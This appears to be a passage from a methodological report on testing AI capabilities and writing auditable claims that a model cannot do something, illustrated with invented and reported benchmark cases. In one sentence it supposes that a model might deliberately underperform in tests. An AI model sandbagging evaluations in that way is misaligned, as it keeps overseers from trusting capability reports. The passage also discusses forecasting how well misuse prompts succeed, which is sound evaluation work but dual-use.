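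The overlap between two teams' discoveries can help estimate how many useful changes both missed. Suppose one team finds ten changes that raise the score, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's changes. If it also found 40% of all useful changes, there are about 20 in total, and the two teams together have missed about six. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Here the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious changes and miss the obscure ones.

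The calculation also requires the teams to work independently. AISI shares negative results so that researchers don't duplicate effort, but a second team that starts from the first team's notes will probably look in the same places. The second team should make its own attempt first, then read the notes and try to combine the best ideas.

### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Testers who try many prompts on the same tasks and report the highest score will, on average, overestimate the best prompt's success rate. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the testers run each one on 100 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 59%, nine points above its true rate.

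The error grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks. It would be about 12.5 points with 100 prompts, and under 5 with 20 prompts on 400 tasks. It is smaller if all the prompts succeed and fail on the same tasks, because their scores then vary together.

The same noise that makes a model look better than it is can also hide a real improvement, so it matters even when the claim is that the model cannot do something. If one of the 20 prompts has a true success rate of 55% and the rest have 50%, the better prompt scores highest less than a quarter of the time. The testers will usually choose one of the others, overstate its score and lose five percentage points of real performance.

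Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh tasks removes the inflation, because luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the same tasks used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no task in more than one set.

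With 100 tasks, that leaves about 25 for the final score. At a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 10 points, so a score from 30% to 70% would be unsurprising. This score avoids the selection error but is too imprecise to show that a model falls short of 60%. The Network acknowledges that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages. Testers with 1,000 tasks could tune on 300 and keep 700 for the final score, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 2 points.

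METR treats a large drop in performance from the tuning tasks to the final ones as a sign that the testers may have fitted their method too closely to the tuning tasks. In that case, METR suggests trying a less specialised version of the method, since a prompt full of advice about particular tasks may hurt performance on new ones.

### Comparing the search with the reference actor's

A search can pass all these checks and still be much smaller than the one the claim is about. METR hoped that a small team with experience and a working setup could follow its procedure within a month. For a team of four, that is 80 person-days, four times the labour of RAND's capable professional and a tenth of the labour available to RAND's ten-person gang. As Redwood Research argues, testers have to compare skills as well as labour, and should count only the time they spent looking for better methods.

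If the testers put in less labour than the gang could, their progress over time can help estimate how much higher the gang might score. Suppose the testers' best score was 52% after 20 working days, 56% after 40 and 60% after 80, a gain of four points with each doubling of effort. The gang's 800 days would be about 3.3 more doublings, so it might reach 73%, and a claim that it cannot reach 70% would be unjustified. If the testers' score had instead stayed at 60% since the tenth day, the shortfall in labour would be less worrying.

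Such a record is weaker evidence than a flat token curve because search results often improve in jumps. Weeks of adjusting prompts may achieve nothing before somebody notices that the harness is deleting the model's reasoning. Testers should still keep the record, including the settings they discarded, because it shows readers what the search covered as well as how long it took.

### What a series of failures rules out

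Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 100 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, because at any higher rate, 100 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Reporting the rate as zero is a statistical error, and it matters most when the user can try again. At a rate of 3%, a user with a reliable verifier has a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts.

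Testing a claim about many attempts therefore takes far more attempts than the claim covers. To show with 95% confidence that a user has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 58,000 attempts without a success. At $3 per attempt, that would cost about $175,000.

The bound applies only to the tested method on the tested task. A hundred failures with one prompt do not establish a bound for another prompt, or for the same prompt in a better harness. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks are also not equivalent to one attempt at each of 100 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will often keep failing it. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, its failures would not support the bound. The slope test, the reading of failed runs, the second team's result and any forecast based on test scores would also be less reliable.

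### Forecasting beyond the test

When full-scale testing is impractical, testers can extrapolate from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used results from a small set of prompts to estimate how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work. They measured each prompt's probability of producing a particular output, even when that probability was tiny. This can distinguish between two prompts that both fail in an ordinary test, such as one that works once in 10,000 attempts and one that works once in 100 million.

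The best prompt in a larger collection usually has a higher probability, p. Jones and colleagues found that −log p for the best prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger collections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The tenth best works once in 10⁸ attempts and the best once in 10⁴, so going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% halves the exponent from 8 to 4. If the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 will work once in 10² attempts and the best of 100,000 once in 10. None of the 1,000 tested prompts would have seemed promising, but the tester would forecast that a large enough group of users will find one that works fairly often.

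Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against collections of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the one tested. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried in that experiment, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average error was still below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is dangerous because a low forecast could support a false claim that a model "cannot" do something.

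Access to output probabilities makes it possible to measure such tiny rates with little compute, but only for one exact wording of an answer. Counting every wording of a useful answer usually requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

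Testers can extrapolate a token curve too. A model at 60% with a g of 5 points would reach about 65% with ten times the tokens if the curve stayed straight. The curve may flatten because the unsolved tasks are usually the hardest or because the harness limits the model. It may also steepen once the budget is large enough to complete tasks that no run could finish before. A forecast for twice the tested budget is therefore much more reliable than one for a hundred times that budget.

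Forecasts from a sample of prompts have a similar weakness. The line is fitted to only ten probabilities, so one unusual prompt can tilt it, and a small test may miss the rare group of prompts that matters most. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the larger collection from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt. An attacker who reads each failed answer and rewrites the prompt may soon be using prompts unlike any in the test.

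## Writing the claim and keeping it current

Suppose a national cybersecurity agency pays for security reviews at small firms because it believes the firms' own web developers can't find login flaws with an inexpensive AI model. If the belief is wrong, the agency is wasting money, but if it ends the reviews too early, the flaws stay in place. It needs a claim that others can check and correct. The form below has a line for each part of such a claim. The model and all the numbers are invented.

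| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model R, release of 15 September 2026, highest reasoning effort |
| Task and success rule | Find and repair one login flaw in each of 200 web applications, with no hint where it is. Hidden tests must confirm that intruders stay out and customers get in. One repair per application. Claim: the model cannot reach 50% |
| Reference actor | One professional web developer with no security training |
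| Access | Public API with normal safeguards and a fine-tuning service |
| Admissible methods | Any prompt, tool or harness, and several attempts if the developer's own tests choose among them. No fine-tuning, because a small firm has no collection of past repairs. No human help during a run |
| Search budget | 20 working days and $4,000 |
| Running budget | 5 million tokens per application, or $5 at the prices of 1 October 2026 |
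| Result | 62 of 200, or 31% (95% interval 25% to 38%) |
| Evidence of thoroughness | 14 of the 138 failures were spurious. The second half of the token budget added 1.5 points. A second team's best method scored 29% |
| Date and re-testing | Tested in October 2026. Start re-testing by 31 January 2027, or after a new release, looser safeguards or a public report of a better method |

The testers should compare the 50% limit with an upper estimate of the score, not with the measured 31%. Counting the 14 spurious failures as successes raises the score to 38%, and sampling error could raise it to 45%. That is still below 50%, so the claim is supported.

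The claim is about one cheap model, and an agency that shortened it to "AI can't find login flaws" would be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Changing one line at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one line of the form. The claim is "unproven" if the upper estimate reaches 50%, and "false" if the score is clearly above 50%.

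| Line changed | New entry | Score | "Cannot reach 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The next release | 58% | False |
| Task | The developer says which file has the flaw | 74% | False |
| Actor | A security specialist with the same time and money | 42% | Unproven |
| Access | Chat window only | 12% | Supported |
| Methods | Fine-tuning on 2,000 past repairs | 61% | False |
| Search budget | 200 working days | 40% | Unproven |
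| Running budget | $500 per application | 41% | Unproven |
| Result | 6 of 20 applications instead of 62 of 200 | 30% | Unproven |
| Thoroughness | 50 of the failures were crashes | 31% | Unproven |
| Date | Somebody relies on the claim in October 2027 | 31% | Unproven |

With only 20 applications, the score hardly changes, but the 95% interval runs from 15% to 52%, so the testers can no longer rule out 50%. With 50 crashes, the true score could be as high as 56%.

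Some lines have an effect only in combination. With the model's full weights, the developer could fine-tune it however she liked, but the score would change little if the methods line excluded fine-tuning. Anyone who widens access should therefore check whether the list of methods still makes sense.

### Auditing Epoch's Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of questions, many of them still unsolved. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures based on these questions, all unsolved as of August (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

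Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the test in enough detail to fill most of the form:

| Line | What Epoch provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A pre-release Astra and four other named models | Whether the released Astra performs the same |
| Task and success rule | Published Lean statements, an automatic proof checker, one attempt each | Almost nothing |
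| Reference actor | No human guidance | Whose effort the score represents |
| Access | Astra before its release | What customers would get |
| Admissible methods | One published harness with mathematical software and 476,000 papers, but no internet | What other harnesses or fine-tuning would add |
| Search budget | None | Labour and money spent improving the harness |
| Running budget | $300 and 72 hours, whichever runs out first | How Astra would have paced itself with a correct meter |
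| Result | 2 of 68, with a standard error | How much an official rerun would vary |
| Thoroughness | Further attempts with Astra | The same for the other models |
| Date and re-testing | Problems open in August 2026, and a rule for removing solved ones | A fixed date for re-testing |

The missing search budget matters most for a negative claim. Epoch's results show that Astra can solve two of the problems, but they don't rule out that someone could get Claude Fable 5.1 to solve one for $300.

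The harness also undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one solution, which had cost $405. But they couldn't undo the effect on Astra's pacing. Its budget tool showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

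Epoch puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000. That figure matches a run that stopped at the intended limit, but at the corrected prices Astra's run must have cost around $37,000.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and other versions of the harness. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems. The solutions to the three additional problems cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so they don't contradict the official score at $300. But "Astra solves 3%" is true only if the claim includes the budget.

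The repeats also make the comparison between models more convincing. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, while each of the other models failed both in its only attempt. Without the repeats, two successes against none would be weak evidence, since that split in Astra's favour would occur about a quarter of the time if Astra and the other model were equally good.

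The repeattempts are less informative about the problems Astra didn't solve. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, about three each, and none succeeded. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and Astra solved two of the five problems it did solve in only one of three attempts. It may well be able to solve some of the 56 at the same budget.

A score of zero here means that a model can't solve the problem *and* write the solution in Lean for $300. The model may still be able to do the mathematics. Epoch gives the example of an 18-page proof, produced by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

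Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A later model may have seen these solutions in training. Epoch can remove the problems solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest. This is a good rule for re-testing because it also corrects the old scores.

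### Auditing a threshold that a model did not reach

Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" in the company's policy. It adds that the model is comparable in this area to Claude Mythos 5 and is "not close" to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

Together, the policy and this summary fill in several lines of the claim. The model is Opus 5, the actor is Anthropic, and the task is to replace its research staff at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic is a good choice of actor because it doesn't need testers to stand in for it. Its own researchers can try giving the model their real work and check the results.

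The summary leaves the lines for the search budget, the result and the uncertainty blank. "Not close" gives a safety margin without a number, so a reader can't tell whether it would still hold after six months of better harnesses. The comparison with Mythos 5 helps only if Anthropic elicited that model well, because if Mythos 5 was underestimated, Opus 5 would be too. A stronger summary would state how much of a sample of research work the model completed without help, what it cost, and how long people had spent looking for a better way to use the model.

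Some of the evidence for such a claim is commercially sensitive, so readers may not see it, but an outside reviewer can partly make up for this by examining it. Anthropic shared an unpublished document with METR for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report. The document included an internal review and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to reach a conclusion that suited Anthropic.

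A completed entry can still be wrong. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the token budget listed for one test from one million to unlimited. A reader of the first version could have concluded that more tokens might raise the score, although the test had no token limit. In June, Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Claude Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". Both corrections are dated, so people who relied on the old entries can find out what changed.

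### Why claims age

A claim can become false even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by using a better harness. A single success can also prompt a wider search. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematical problem. Epoch then found that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's harness.

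Access can also widen over time. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A claim based on the assumption that people would use Astra in separate, supervised sessions might need a new test, even though OpenAI hadn't released a new model.

Prices are harder to allow for, because the number of tokens a dollar buys changes over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured this change from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. Posted prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year. At constant quality, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The second decline is steeper because new models are more capable than old ones but cost about the same.

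If both rates continued, the running budget for Model R would change as follows:

| Budget set in October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 spent on Model R buys | 5.4 million tokens | 5.8 million tokens |
| $5 spent on an equally good model buys | 8.3 million tokens | 13.9 million tokens |
| 5 million tokens from an equally good model cost | $3.00 | $1.80 |

These figures illustrate the drift and aren't a forecast. Zhu's central estimate places the whole decline in constant-quality prices in 2025, half of it in two months when new models appeared, and shows no decline from January to July 2026.

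Cheaper tokens alone would hardly affect the claim about Model R. Its score was rising by about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so even 8.3 million tokens would add only about one point. The effect could be much larger on a claim that *no* model a developer can run for $5 reaches 50%. Zhu cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $65 per application this year would cost $5 next year.

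It is unclear whether Epoch's estimate applies to ordinary tasks. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell, and a revision in November 2026 withdrew an earlier result on the subject. But the data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they can't refute it.

Prices can also rise. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google set the price of Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 per million output tokens until 30 November and $20 afterwards. A $300 budget would then buy half as many output tokens.

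A token budget avoids these changes but hides differences in cost. For another set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens per run. At the prices TecAdmin lists, that many tokens cost $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

The cost of a run also depends on the kind of tokens it uses, so two runs with the same total can cost very different amounts. In one setting with the model Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost. Most of the other tokens were cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and which it charges for at a much lower rate.

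*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that price changes can reverse which of two tasks is cheaper. For example, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a task that uses a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $1.05, while one that uses 200,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $0.70. If the output price doubles, the first task costs $1.10 and the second costs $1.20.

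The best entry for a running budget gives it in both tokens and money and explains how to convert between them. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) does this by applying DeepSeek's prices of 23 September 2026 to recorded counts of input and output tokens. It assumes no discounts and notes that the totals leave out the cost of the model that judged the results. Anyone can recalculate these costs when prices change. Adamczewski and Bloom could correct Astra's score only because they had kept its token counts.

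### Safety margins and re-testing dates

A safety margin is the distance testers leave between their estimate and the limit in the claim. It has to cover measurement error, methods the testers missed, and improvements people will make before the next test. Model R scored 31% and the limit is 50%, so the margin is 19 points. Spurious failures and sampling error use up 14 of them, which leaves 5 for missed methods and future improvements.

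The remaining margin can help set a date for re-testing. If U is the upper estimate, L the limit and r the expected monthly rise in the score, the margin lasts (L − U)/r months. Suppose new public harnesses have been raising Model R's score on the tuning applications by 1.25 points a month. The margin will then last 5/1.25 = 4 months, until the end of February 2027. Since a new test takes a month, the testers should start by 31 January.

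This calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of r, and progress often comes in jumps. A 5-point margin would not have covered the change in Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Testers therefore need both a re-test date and a list of events that trigger an earlier re-test. They can run the best new public harness on the tuning applications every month, which costs about $500 for Model R, and repeat the full test if the score rises by more than 3 points.

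A wider margin isn't always safer. If the agency had required a margin of 20 points above the measured score, it would have rejected the claim and might have ended the security reviews while developers could still repair only about a third of the flaws. For dangerous skills, a wider margin makes sense because wrongly saying a model lacks such a skill usually does more harm than wrongly saying it has one. The margin should be widest before an irreversible step such as releasing the weights.

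### A sentence short enough for policy

Ministers and journalists won't read ten lines for every claim, and a law can't list the settings of each harness. A form that nobody reads may do less good than a rough sentence that everyone understands. The claim about Model R fits into one sentence:

> In October 2026, a web developer with API access, 20 working days to prepare and $5 per application could not get Model R to repair half of a set of hidden login flaws without fine-tuning it. Testers should check again by 31 January 2027.

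The sentence leaves out the measured score, so a reader can't tell whether the margin was comfortable or narrow. It also leaves out what counted as a repair and any evidence that the testers searched well. These omissions matter less if the sentence links to the full form, which a specialist can check for the minister.

Companies already publish shorter claims that include some of these limits. Epoch concludes that "in this scaffold, at this budget, Astra solved about 3%" of its problems, which is concise and clear as long as the budget is stated nearby. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". That wording is acceptable in a claim that a model *can* do something, but it would be useless in a claim that a model *cannot*, because any later success could be attributed to better tools.

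Thresholds need the same care. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is that a model can develop working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This rules out human help but sets no number for "many" and no limit on cost, so a model could meet it whether each exploit cost $10 or $10 million. A writer who has to shorten a sentence further should keep the actor, the access, the budget and the date, because readers will otherwise assume their own.
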